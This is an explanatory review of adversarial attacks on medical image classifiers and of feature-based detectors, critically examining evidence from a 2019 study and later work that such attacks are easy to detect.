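# Are adversarial perturbations on medical images easier to detect?

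## How diagnostic models are fooled and how detectors look for it

An adversarial example is an image altered by a small, computed perturbation so that a model misclassifies it. The change is usually too faint for a person to tell the altered image from the original, or clean, one. Researchers first studied the effect on natural images, the everyday photographs in datasets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and later on medical images. Neural networks can grade eye disease from photographs of the retina, look for pneumonia in chest X-rays and separate benign moles from melanoma, and an attacker could have reasons to tamper with the images used for any of these tasks. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) mention insurance fraud, false claims for reimbursement and deliberate misdiagnosis as possible motives.

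One response to adversarial attacks is to leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector, a separate test of whether an input is clean or adversarial. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) suggests that a system could stop operating autonomously and call in a human when the detector flags an input. Detectors have scored very well on medical images, apparently better than on natural ones, but how meaningful those scores are depends on which attacks the researchers tested, what the detector measures and what the attacker knew.

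### From a photograph to a probability

The 2019 study by Ma and colleagues includes a classifier for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The images come from a public collection of more than 80,000 retinal photographs, each with one of five severity grades. The study merges these grades into two classes, "referable" disease (moderate or worse) and everything else.

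The network is ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer design, already trained on ImageNet. It takes in a photograph as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Each layer computes new numbers, called features, from those of the layer before. Ma and colleagues replaced the top of ResNet-50 with a layer of 128 neurons followed by a two-output layer. The 128 numbers computed by those neurons are the penultimate-layer features, and most of the detectors below work on them.

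The last step is simple arithmetic. For each class $k$ the network takes a weighted sum of the features $z_n$, adds a constant, and gets a score called a logit:

$$l_k = \sum_n w_{nk} z_n + b_k$$

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

If the logit is 1.5 for "referable" and −0.5 for "not referable", the probability of referable disease is about 88%. If an attack moves the logits to −2 and 2, the probability drops to about 2%.

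With two classes, the output probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, which is determined by a single direction in the 128-dimensional feature space. A photograph's features can move far in the other 127 directions without changing the diagnosis, so a network can be very confident about features that resemble nothing in its training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, give this overconfidence as their reason for examining the inside of the network instead of its output probabilities.

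### The standard attacks

Attack studies set a perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, which is the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. This limit is written as $\lVert x_{adv} - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$, where the $L_\infty$ norm is the biggest change anywhere in the image. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a brightness level from 0 to 255, so a budget of 1/255 allows a shift of one level, such as from 120 to 119 or 121. Some experiments use smaller budgets, and Ma and colleagues went down to 0.2/255. Changes that small exist only while the image is in memory as decimal numbers, since saving it as an ordinary 8-bit file would round them away.

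The best-known explanation of why one brightness level matters comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a 2014 paper that argues that neural networks behave too much like linear functions. A linear function adds up its weighted inputs, so many small changes can produce a large one. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, if all 150,528 values move by 1/255 in the most damaging direction, the weighted sum shifts by about 590 times the average size of a weight. Metzen and colleagues describe a rival explanation by Tanay and Griffin, who attribute the problem to decision boundaries that run close to the data at a slight tilt.

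Finding the damaging direction is cheap. Training already requires the gradient of the loss, a measure of the network's error, with respect to the weights, and an attacker computes the gradient with respect to the pixels instead. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same 2014 paper, takes one step of full size:

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

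Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $y$ the correct label. Every pixel value moves up or down by exactly $\epsilon$, whichever increases the error.

The basic iterative method (BIM), from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and clipping the result to stay within the budget. An attacker can stop at the first wrong answer or keep going. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* that this choice lets the attacker control how far the image moves past the decision boundary. Projected gradient descent (PGD), from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), is nearly the same procedure. In the medical studies, it differs from BIM by starting from a random point inside the budget.

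The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attacks, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), work on the logits directly. If $t$ is the class the attacker wants and $Z_i$ are the logits, the attack minimises

$$\max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i - Z_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

This quantity falls until the target class's score exceeds the next highest by $\kappa$, then stops falling. A larger $\kappa$ gives a more confident wrong answer. The $L_2$ version also minimises the size of the change, while the medical studies mostly use an $L_\infty$ version that takes PGD-style steps within a fixed limit.

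Some papers use untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong answer, and others use targeted attacks, which aim for a particular one. A two-class diagnosis has only one possible wrong answer, so the two kinds of attack have the same goal.

All four count as standard attacks here because they target the classifier's output and their formulas contain no term for a detector.

### Detectors that read the features

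*Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes detection as a two-class problem, with clean images labelled 0 and adversarial images labelled 1. The difficulty is finding a measurement that separates the two classes.

Feinman and colleagues begin from the idea that real images occupy only a thin, low-dimensional region, a manifold, within the space of all possible pixel grids. A perturbation that changes the model's answer but not the picture's meaning should push the image off that region. Their kernel density (KD) score checks whether it has:

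$$KD(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|} \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z(x) - z(x_i) \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

$X_t$ is the set of training images of the class that the network has just predicted, $z$ stands for the penultimate-layer features, and $\sigma$ is a bandwidth that sets how quickly a training image's contribution falls with distance. Because of the minus sign, closer images contribute more. A training image at distance $\sigma$ adds 0.37 to the sum, and one at distance $3\sigma$ adds about 0.0001. A low total means that the network has diagnosed referable retinopathy for an image whose features are far from those of the referable cases it trained on. If $\sigma$ is too small, normal images can fall in gaps between training points and look isolated. If it is too large, the sum barely distinguishes near images from distant ones.

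Density fails when the adversarial example lands close to the training images of the wrong class. For the case where it is also close to the decision boundary, Feinman and colleagues add a second score, Bayesian uncertainty (BU). It relies on dropout, a training device that switches off randomly chosen neurons. Normally dropout stops once training ends. Here the detector keeps it on, passes the same image through the network $T = 50$ times, and measures how much the predictions $\hat{y}_i$ vary:

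$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \hat{y}_i^{\top}\hat{y}_i - \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat{y}_i\right)^{\top}\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat{y}_i\right)$$

The dropout test assumes that switching off a few neurons is likely to change the network's answer on an adversarial example. An image that lies near the wrong class but far from any decision boundary can go undetected by both the dropout score and the density score, and Feinman and colleagues acknowledge that such "pockets" are hard to detect.

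Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) asks how the data spread out around a point instead of how many neighbours it has. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, a paper with the same first author as the retinal study, explain it through the volume of a ball. Double the radius of a disc and its area grows fourfold; double the radius of a solid ball and its volume grows eightfold. The growth rate reveals the dimension. Formally, if $F(r)$ is the probability that another data point lies within distance $r$, LID is the limit of $rF'(r)/F(r)$ as $r$ shrinks to zero. In practice the detector estimates it from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

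$$\widehat{LID} = \frac{k}{\ln(r_k/r_1) + \ln(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \ln(r_k/r_k)}$$

If the logarithms average 0.5, the estimate is 2. If they average 0.1, because nearly all the neighbours are about equally far away, it is 10. On this account, adversarial examples should score higher because an attack may change every pixel independently, which moves the image out of the low-dimensional region where real images lie. The adversarial example's neighbours then come from several such regions. LID can also distinguish points that density can't. In an example from the 2018 paper, two points have the same kernel density and the same average distance to their neighbours, but estimated LIDs of about 1.5 and 4.4. The detector computes a LID score at every layer of the network and feeds the scores to logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns how much weight to give each one.

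Lee and colleagues assume that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud, and that all the clouds have the same shape. They estimate a centre $\hat\mu_c$ for each class and one shared covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$, which records how widely the features vary and how they vary together. The confidence score for an image with features $f(x)$ is

$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\left(f(x) - \hat\mu_c\right)^{\top} \hat\Sigma^{-1} \left(f(x) - \hat\mu_c\right)$$

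which is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre. Dividing by the covariance makes the distance relative to normal variation. If one feature has a standard deviation of 5 and another, unrelated to it, has 0.5, then straying by 2 adds 0.16 to the squared distance in the first case and 16 in the second. The Gaussian assumption has some justification: for classes with a shared covariance, the exact probabilities take the same mathematical form as softmax. That makes it plausible for the penultimate layer, but it does not prove that real features follow it. Lee and colleagues also score the earlier layers and combine all of them with logistic regression.

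The term "Mahalanobis distance" refers to more than one formula. Yao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, fit a single Gaussian to the features of all classes together, so their version measures distance from the overall centre of the training data rather than from the nearest class. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) calls this version "marginal".

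The remaining family skips the hand-made score and trains a classifier on the features themselves. Metzen and colleagues attach a small neural network to an intermediate layer and train it to output the probability that the input is adversarial. Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), in *SafetyNet*, first round each late-layer activation to one of a few values and then give the resulting code $c$ to a support vector machine (SVM) that compares it with stored examples $c_i$:

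$$f(c) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert c - c_i \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) + b$$

The $y_i$ mark which stored examples are adversarial, and the weights $\alpha_i$ and constant $b$ come from training. The hypothesis is that attacks produce activation patterns that natural inputs do not. The rounding is also meant to deny an attacker a usable gradient. In the 2019 medical study, "DFeat" is a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) trained on the raw penultimate-layer features, and "QFeat" is an SVM trained on rounded ones.

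Feinman and colleagues object that a trained detector learns only from the attacks its makers generated, and that nobody knows how much of the space of possible attacks those cover. The objection is fair, and it also applies to detectors based on kernel density or Mahalanobis distance. Those scores can be computed from clean images alone, but the logistic regression that turns them into a decision usually learns from adversarial examples too. Lee and colleagues try to limit this dependence by tuning their detector on FGSM alone and testing it on other attacks.

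### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each image a suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score is above a chosen threshold. For example, ten clean images might score 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 20, and five adversarial examples might score 8.5, 12, 15, 18 and 25.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a threshold. It is the chance that a random adversarial example scores as more suspicious than a random clean image. There are 50 pairs here. The adversarial example at 8.5 outscores eight clean images, those at 12, 15 and 18 outscore nine each, and the one at 25 outscores all ten. That makes 45 pairs, for an AUC of 90%. Guessing gives 50%. An AUC well below 50% means that the adversarial examples look less suspicious than clean images, which can happen when an attacker pushes features towards the centre of the clean data.

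TPR@90 is the share of adversarial examples caught when the threshold is set so that 10% of clean images trigger a false alarm. In the example, one clean image in ten may exceed the threshold, so the threshold is set just above 9. Four of the five adversarial examples exceed it, so TPR@90 is 80%. A 10% false alarm rate is lenient, since a clinic that screens 1,000 clean photographs would have to recheck 100 of them. Lee and colleagues use a stricter setting, at which 95% of clean images must pass, so their figures are not directly comparable with TPR@90 figures.

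### What the attacker knows

In a white-box setting, the attacker knows the classifier's parameters and can compute its gradients exactly. An attacker without that access can train a surrogate model on the same task, attack the surrogate, and send the resulting images to the target. This often works because an image that fools one network tends to fool others, even when their architectures or training data differ. This property is called transferability.

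Attackers also differ in what they know about the detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three levels. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training method, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker has everything, including the detector's parameters. The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) uses the same three levels and lists them separately from the white-box and black-box labels, which describe access to the classifier.

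The term "white-box" can mislead readers of the medical papers. Yao and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows the classifier's parameters but not the detector's strategy or parameters. A detector that catches "white-box" attacks may therefore have been tested only on attacks that were not designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner consider this the weakest test, one that any serious defence should pass.

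An adaptive attack tries to fool the classifier and pass detection at the same time. Metzen and colleagues call its author a dynamic adversary, and Lu and colleagues call the attack Type II, with Type I for attacks on the classifier alone. The simplest recipe mixes two goals into one loss, which the attacker maximises by small steps within the budget:

$$(1-\sigma)\,J_{cls}(x, y_{true}) + \sigma\,J_{det}(x, 1)$$

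$J_{cls}$ is the classifier's error on the true label, and $J_{det}(x, 1)$ is the detector's error when the right answer is "adversarial". The parameter $\sigma$, between 0 and 1 and unrelated to the bandwidth above, sets how much weight the attack gives to evading the detector. With $\sigma = 0$, the attack reduces to BIM. Carlini and Wagner warn that the choice of loss is critical, because an obvious loss that is hard to optimize can make a weak detector look strong. An attacker who cannot see the detector can still adapt by training a substitute and attacking that, or by moving the image's features towards those of clean images in the hope that any detector will accept them.

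## The evidence that attacks on medical images are easy to detect

The claim that attacks on medical images are easy to detect comes from a 2019 preprint by Ma and colleagues, which *Pattern Recognition* published in 2021. They were studying why diagnostic networks are so easy to fool, and were surprised to find that the images that fooled the networks were also easy to detect. They argue that an attack leaves an image looking the same to a person but gives it features "fundamentally different" from those of a clean image. If so, an off-the-shelf classifier applied to those features should be enough to detect attacks on images of retinas, lungs or moles, including kinds of attack it wasn't trained on.

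The main results are impressive, but some detectors did much worse than others, and parts of the experiment are weaker tests than a reader might assume from those results.

### Three diagnoses, four attacks, four detectors

The study covers three two-class diagnoses. Besides the retinal photographs, the researchers used chest X-rays from a public database to train a network to tell normal lungs from pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest cavity. They trained another network on dermoscopy images, which are close-up photographs of the skin, to tell benign moles from melanoma. Each diagnosis had its own ResNet-50, which the researchers trained for 200 passes through the medical images and then left unchanged.

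They split each dataset into three parts so that they could train and test the detectors on images that were not used to train the diagnostic network.

| Dataset | Images for training the network | Images for training detectors | Images for testing detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | 75,397 | 8,515 | 2,129 |
| Chest X-rays | 53,219 | 6,706 | 1,677 |
| Dermoscopy | 18,438 | 426 | 107 |

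They kept the images from each detector set that the network diagnosed correctly, and attacked each one with FGSM, BIM, PGD and the $L_\infty$ version of CW. BIM took 40 steps, each a fortieth of the perturbation budget. PGD and CW took 20 steps, each a tenth of the budget, which is enough to cross the permitted range and keep adjusting at its edge. All the attacks used the network's exact gradients, and none was designed to evade the detector.

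The detectors were kernel density, LID, DFeat (the random forest on raw penultimate-layer features) and QFeat (the SVM on rounded ones). Each was trained on clean and attacked versions of the detector-training images, then tested against the same kind of attack on the test images. The AUCs, in percent, were as follows.

| Dataset | Attack | Kernel density | DFeat | LID | QFeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
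| Retinal photographs | FGSM | 100 | 99.97 | 94.20 | 98.87 |
| | BIM | 100 | 100 | 99.63 | 99.82 |
| | PGD | 100 | 100 | 99.52 | 99.91 |
| | CW | 100 | 99.99 | 99.20 | 99.95 |
| Chest X-rays | FGSM | 99.29 | 99.97 | 78.40 | 87.63 |
| | BIM | 100 | 100 | 96.92 | 96.35 |
| | PGD | 100 | 100 | 95.20 | 92.07 |
| | CW | 100 | 100 | 96.74 | 99.16 |
| Dermoscopy | FGSM | 100 | 98.65 | 64.83 | 86.53 |
| | BIM | 100 | 99.77 | 95.37 | 89.27 |
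| | PGD | 100 | 99.48 | 92.72 | 95.45 |
| | CW | 100 | 99.78 | 95.90 | 93.92 |

Kernel density has a perfect score in eleven of the twelve cells and 99.29% in the other. DFeat's lowest score is 98.65%. The results for these two detectors are the basis for the abstract's claim that simple detectors achieve AUCs above 98%. Ma and colleagues contrast these AUCs with the scores below 80% that earlier papers reported for some attacks on natural images.

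LID and QFeat detect attacks less reliably. Against FGSM on dermoscopy images, LID's AUC is 64.83%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. QFeat's AUC falls below 90% in three cells. Attacks are therefore easy to detect with some measurements of the features but not with others.

LID detected FGSM least well on every dataset, which is a little odd because FGSM is the crudest of the four attacks. A single step may disturb the features less than twenty or forty steps do. FGSM was also the least successful at changing the diagnosis, and the description of the setup doesn't mention removing failed attacks. Some of the attacked images that LID missed may therefore have kept their correct diagnosis, in which case they weren't adversarial examples in the usual sense.

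For every attack, LID's scores also fall from retinas to chest X-rays to moles, as does the number of images available to train the detector. A shortage of training data would explain the lower scores, but the datasets differ in many other ways, and three datasets are too few to tell which difference is responsible.

### The test on unfamiliar attacks

A clinic wouldn't know which attack to expect, so a detector that recognises only the attack it trained on has limited use. In the accepted manuscript of their study, Ma and colleagues apply detectors trained on one attack to the others and report scores of 100%. They conclude that such detectors transfer well to unforeseen attacks.

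That conclusion should be discounted somewhat, because the researchers pooled the detector-training and detector-testing images for this test, so the examples on both sides came from the same underlying pictures. A detector might train on an X-ray and its FGSM version, for example, and then be tested on the PGD version of the same X-ray. It would already have trained on a labelled image very similar to the test image. A random forest in particular can come close to memorising its training examples, so a perfect score could mean either that the detector learned something general about attacks or that it memorised the pictures. Training on FGSM versions of one group of images and testing on PGD versions of another would help separate these explanations.

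The manuscript is also unclear about which detector produced the perfect transfer scores, which are attributed to QFeat in the text but to DFeat in the table's caption. The discrepancy matters because the two detectors perform differently, and QFeat didn't reach 100% in any cell of the main table, even against the attacks it was trained on. If the transfer results belong to QFeat, it did better on unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones, most likely because images were reused. If they belong to DFeat, the perfect scores are less surprising.

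The other attacks may not have been very unfamiliar, since all four move the pixels by the sign of a gradient within an $L_\infty$ limit. Transfer among them is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about detecting an attack built on another principle.

### Small numbers and an easy shortcut

The dermoscopy test set has 107 images, and the network diagnosed 87.62% of the clean ones correctly, so only about 94 would have qualified for attack. A standard approximation puts the 95% range for LID's score of 64.83% at roughly 57% to 73%. The perfect scores are uncertain too, because a detector that catches all of 94 attacked images could still have a true miss rate of around 3%. The retinal and chest sets are more than fifteen times larger, so they don't have this problem.

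A detector can also have a high AUC and still miss a small group of attacks entirely. LID's AUCs against BIM and CW on dermoscopy images, for example, are about 95%. A detector would have an AUC of exactly 95% if it ranked 95% of attacked images above every clean image and the other 5% below every clean image. Any threshold low enough to catch that 5% would also flag every clean image, so an attacker who could find such images could evade the detector despite its high AUC.

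The chest X-ray results raise a different worry. Ma and colleagues report that the network diagnosed 94.89% of clean chest images correctly, but its diagnostic AUC (how reliably it ranks diseased lungs above normal ones) was only 73.87%. If the two classes were equally common, an accuracy of 94.89% would force the AUC up to about 90% or more. Both figures can be right only if the rarer class makes up at most about a fifth of the test images and the more common class makes up roughly 85% or more of the correctly diagnosed ones.

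This gives a detector a shortcut. Every successful attack flips the diagnosis, so the network gives most clean images the common diagnosis and most successfully attacked images the rare one. A detector that used only the diagnosis, and flagged every image given the rare one, would catch about 85% of successfully attacked images and flag about 15% of clean images. Its AUC would be about 85%, or higher if the classes are more imbalanced than the minimum. That beats LID's 78.40% against FGSM and is close to QFeat's 87.63%.

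DFeat and QFeat both learn from labelled examples, and the features they use determine the diagnosis, so they could use this shortcut. It is unlikely to fully explain a score of 99% or 100%. But 50% is the wrong baseline for the chest X-rays, and a fairer test would use equal numbers of clean and attacked images within each *predicted* class, so that the diagnosis wouldn't help tell them apart.

Anyone repeating the study would have to guess some details. The perturbation budget is missing from the section on detection. The attack experiments use budgets from 0.2/255 to 5/255, with detailed results at 1/255, so 1/255 is a reasonable guess, but later work shows that the budget can greatly affect detection. The description of kernel density is also inconsistent. It is defined using the logits, but the experiment is described as using the penultimate-layer features. A two-class network has only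 two logits, and an attack that continues after the diagnosis flips can drive them to values rarely seen in clean images. Near-perfect detection would therefore be much less remarkable with two logits than with 128 features.

### A detector that trains only on clean images

In *Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Medical Images* (2020), Li and Zhu objected that the detectors in the 2019 study depend on a predefined set of attacks. They built a detector and trained it without any attacked images. This also rules out the shortcut described above, since the detector has no attacked images from which to learn that a rare diagnosis is suspicious.

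They used ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions. Their network was DenseNet-121, a 121-layer design in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers. From the end of that network they took 1,024 features for every clean training image and fitted a single Gaussian cloud with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. A new image with features $y$ then gets the score

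$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(y-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu) + \ln|\Sigma| + d\ln(2\pi)\right]$$

where $d = 1024$. Only the first term varies from image to image, and it is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the overall centre of the clean data. The detector rejects an image when its score falls below a threshold that 95% of the training images pass.

The covariance matrix has more than half a million distinct entries, so its estimate is bound to be poor in some directions of the feature space. Li and Zhu add a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal, which keeps the inverse from becoming extremely large in directions where the clean features hardly vary. They also compute the logarithm of the probability because, with 1,024 features, the probability itself is so small that a computer would round it to zero.

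For comparison, they tried two other methods that need only clean data. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a point as abnormal if it takes only a few splits to separate it from the rest. A one-class SVM learns a boundary around the clean data and rejects whatever falls outside.

The test used 1,000 clean X-rays and 1,000 attacked ones for each of FGSM, BIM, PGD and the momentum iterative method (MIM), a variant of BIM that carries part of each step's direction into the next. In the white-box setting, the attacks used DenseNet-121's gradients, with a budget of 0.02. In the black-box setting, they used a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, with a budget of 0.05. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, these budgets are about 5/255 and 13/255, well above the 1/255 that was usually enough to fool the networks in the 2019 study, and budgets that large probably made detection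 easier.

The results are F1 scores, $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision (the share of flagged images that were attacked) and $R$ is recall (the share of attacked images that were flagged).

| Setting | Detector | FGSM | BIM | PGD | MIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Gaussian model | 0.936 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| | One-class SVM | 0.870 | 0.931 | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| | Isolation forest | 0.838 | 0.874 | 0.874 | 0.874 |
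| Black-box | Gaussian model | 0.958 | 0.924 | 0.903 | 0.957 |
| | One-class SVM | 0.903 | 0.777 | 0.754 | 0.859 |
| | Isolation forest | 0.871 | 0.759 | 0.735 | 0.837 |

Li and Zhu report an F1 of 0.5 for a system with no detector, which is odd because a system that never raises an alarm has a recall of zero. The figure would make sense as accuracy on a test set split evenly between attacked and clean images. Which measure they used makes little difference for high scores. If the detector caught all 1,000 attacked images and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones, its accuracy would be 0.975 and its F1 would be 0.976. The Gaussian model scored 0.975 against three of the white-box attacks, so it probably missed almost no attacked images, and nearly all of its errors were the false alarms that the threshold allows. If the false alarm rate was 5% throughout, the model caught about 92% of white-box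 FGSM images and about 86% of black-box PGD images.

These results fit the 2019 ones fairly well. Detection works without attacked training examples and on a different network, and FGSM is again harder to detect than the iterative attacks in the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, however, FGSM is the easiest of the four to detect. Li and Zhu attribute this to iterative attacks building up noise in the features of whichever network supplies the gradients. When that network is a surrogate, the attack disturbs the surrogate's features more than the target's.

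An image that disturbs the target less should also be less likely to fool it, and the black-box attacks did less damage. Without a detector, the diagnostic AUC on the mixed set of clean and attacked images fell to between 0.59 and 0.70 under white-box attack, but only to between 0.72 and 0.75 under black-box attack. With the Gaussian model as the detector, it was between 0.80 and 0.82 in every case. The network alone scored 0.817 on clean images. The highest score with the detector was 0.820, and Li and Zhu suggest that the detector may have helped by rejecting unusual clean images that the network would have misclassified. That is plausible, but a gain of 0.003 is weak evidence for it.

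Mohandas and Manwani (2023), in *Features Normalisation and Standardisation (FNS)*, present another detector, inspired by this work, that uses a network's features and is trained without attacked examples. They also report that it detects unseen attacks in both settings.

### Weaker results on scans of cancer

The closest later repeat of the 2019 study has more mixed results. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, trained VGG16 networks, an older 16-layer design, to recognise malignancy in lung CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI scans. They balanced the two classes in each dataset, which removes most of the shortcut available in the 2019 study's chest X-rays.

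They trained five detectors on clean images and BIM attacks, then tested them on BIM, PGD and FGSM attacks on other images. Two of the detectors were complete networks, a ResNet50 and a DenseNet-121, that learned to recognise attacks directly from the picture. The other three were a random forest, an SVM and a logistic regression, all working on features from a DenseNet-121. Against PGD with a budget of 0.004, or about 1/255, the accuracies for three of the five were:

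| Detector | CT | Mammograms | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.7% | 99.9% | 80.5% |
| Random forest on features | 90.6% | 67.1% | 86.9% |

The random forest is the detector most like DFeat, which did very well in 2019. Here the random forest was the worst of the five overall, and its accuracy on mammograms was only 17 points above chance. These are accuracies, not AUCs, so a badly placed threshold could explain some of the drop. The more important difference is probably the source of the features. DFeat uses features from the network under attack, which the attack has to change to alter the diagnosis. Joel and colleagues took theirs from a separate DenseNet-121, which the attack wasn't designed to affect. If so, their result narrows the 2019 finding rather than contradicting it. A simple classifier may do very well with the attacked network's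 own features but only moderately well with another network's.

The ResNet50 scores also provide some of the evidence that the 2019 transfer test couldn't. This detector was trained on BIM attacks and still detected PGD attacks on images from a separate test set. However, BIM and PGD are similar, and the training and test sets may not have been fully separate, because the MRI data include about 4,000 lesions from 831 patients and the description of the split doesn't mention keeping each patient's lesions in the same set.

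Every detector was more accurate on larger perturbations, and small ones often went undetected. Joel and colleagues point out that many earlier medical studies tested detectors at a single perturbation size, which would hide this effect. Training on smaller perturbations helped until the clean and attacked images became too alike for the detector to learn the difference. Small perturbations are also less likely to change the diagnosis, so many of the missed images were harmless. But perturbations of 0.004 were harmful, cutting the networks' accuracy to about 25% or less, and the random forest still struggled to detect them in mammograms.

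They also measured how a detector affects the accuracy of the whole system. On test sets that were half clean and half BIM images, the undefended networks were right about half the time. When the ResNet50 detector discarded the images it flagged, accuracy rose to 75.63% for CT, 76.43% for mammograms and 74.07% for MRI. The CT and mammogram figures almost exactly match the networks' accuracy on clean images alone, so the detector had removed nearly all of the damage. The MRI network had scored 92.4% on clean images, so much of the damage remained. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images with correct labels, did better on MRI, reaching 87.88%.

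### Newer networks

Most of this evidence comes from ResNets and DenseNets, which are convolutional networks, meaning that their layers slide small filters across the image. Vision transformers instead cut the image into patches and let every patch influence every other, so an attack may not disturb their features in the same way.

A short literature search in October 2026 found only one recent study that tested one of these feature-based detectors on a vision transformer. It found none on medical foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many medical images and then adapted to particular tasks. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) compared a Mahalanobis detector with their own on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and brain MRI scans. They used two convolutional networks, ResNet50V2 and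 InceptionV3, and a vision transformer, ViT-B16.

They report, without giving figures for it, that the Mahalanobis detector did well against typical white-box attacks but was less accurate than their own method on all three networks and raised more false alarms. To save computation, they ran it on only the dense layer of the transformer, but on three layers of each convolutional network. The study therefore doesn't show whether attacks are easier or harder to detect from a transformer's features than from a ResNet's.

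The results for their own detector weakly suggest that attacks on transformers are harder to detect. This detector adds faint random noise to an image and flags it if the network's output changes by an unusually large amount. It caught about 97% of attacked images on the ResNet, 96% on InceptionV3 and 92% on the transformer, with about 3% false alarms on each. But it doesn't use the network's features, so kernel density or DFeat could perform quite differently.

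The design of the attacks may also have favoured the noise method over the Mahalanobis detector. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska stopped each iterative attack as soon as the diagnosis changed, which leaves the image just past the decision boundary, where a little noise can push it back. In 2019 the iterative attacks ran for a fixed number of steps and could keep disturbing the features after the diagnosis changed, which should help a detector that measures distance from clean data. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska also discarded failed attacks, which seems to have raised their detection rate. On chest X-rays with the ResNet, their detector caught about 99% of successful attacks, but only 86.1% of all attacks when the failed ones were included.

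## Why attacked medical images stand out in the model's features

Many attacks on medical images change each pixel value by at most one brightness level, yet the best detectors catch nearly all of them. Most feature-based detectors in effect compare how far an image's features lie from those of clean images with how much the features of clean images differ from each other. So an attack on a medical image could stand out because it moves the features further than an attack on a photograph does, or because the features of clean medical images are more alike than those of clean photographs.

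Researchers have proposed explanations of both kinds. The explanations are compatible, but they make different predictions about when detection should fail.

### Simple representations and misplaced attention

Ma and colleagues compared how a ResNet-50 responds to medical images and to ImageNet photographs. Each convolutional layer produces a stack of maps that record how strongly the layer responds at each position in the image, and they averaged each stack into a single map. At an intermediate layer, the averaged maps for photographs contained complex shapes, while those for medical images were "rather simple". At a deeper layer, the response to a photograph covered a large area of the map, but the response to a medical image often covered only a small region. Attacks also distorted the maps for medical images more than those for photographs. Ma and colleagues argue that a slight distortion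 is easier to see in a nearly empty map than in a busy one.

This argument requires the maps of clean medical images to be both simple and similar to one another. In an invented example, photographs activate 30 of a map's 49 cells on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and retinal images activate 6, with a standard deviation of 1. An attack that activates 5 extra cells puts the photograph one standard deviation above its average and the retinal image five above. This difference comes from the standard deviations, not the averages. If clean retinal images activated anywhere from 0 to 15 cells, 5 extra would look normal.

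Medical images plausibly meet this condition because hospitals take them in standard ways. Every retinal photograph shows much the same round field with branching vessels, and every frontal chest X-ray shows two lungs on either side of a heart. ImageNet photographs share no such layout.

This also resolves an apparent contradiction in the 2019 study, which lists "complex biological textures" among the reasons medical images are easy to attack. Its evidence was a set of saliency maps, which mark the pixels where a change would affect the loss most. In some medical images, the marked areas were unusually large. But texture is fine detail within one image, so a retina can have intricate texture and still share its layout with every other retina. A network that needs only a few patterns to reach a diagnosis can also discard most of the texture before its final layers, so the learned representation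 can be homogeneous even when the pixels are complex.

Ma and colleagues also used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the regions that contribute most to the score for a chosen class. When they attacked a photograph of a cat, the hottest region stayed on the cat, moving from its ear to its face. On medical images, it moved from the lesion to regions irrelevant to the diagnosis. They conclude that attacks exploit a wide area outside the lesion, and that this is why the resulting features look so different from normal ones.

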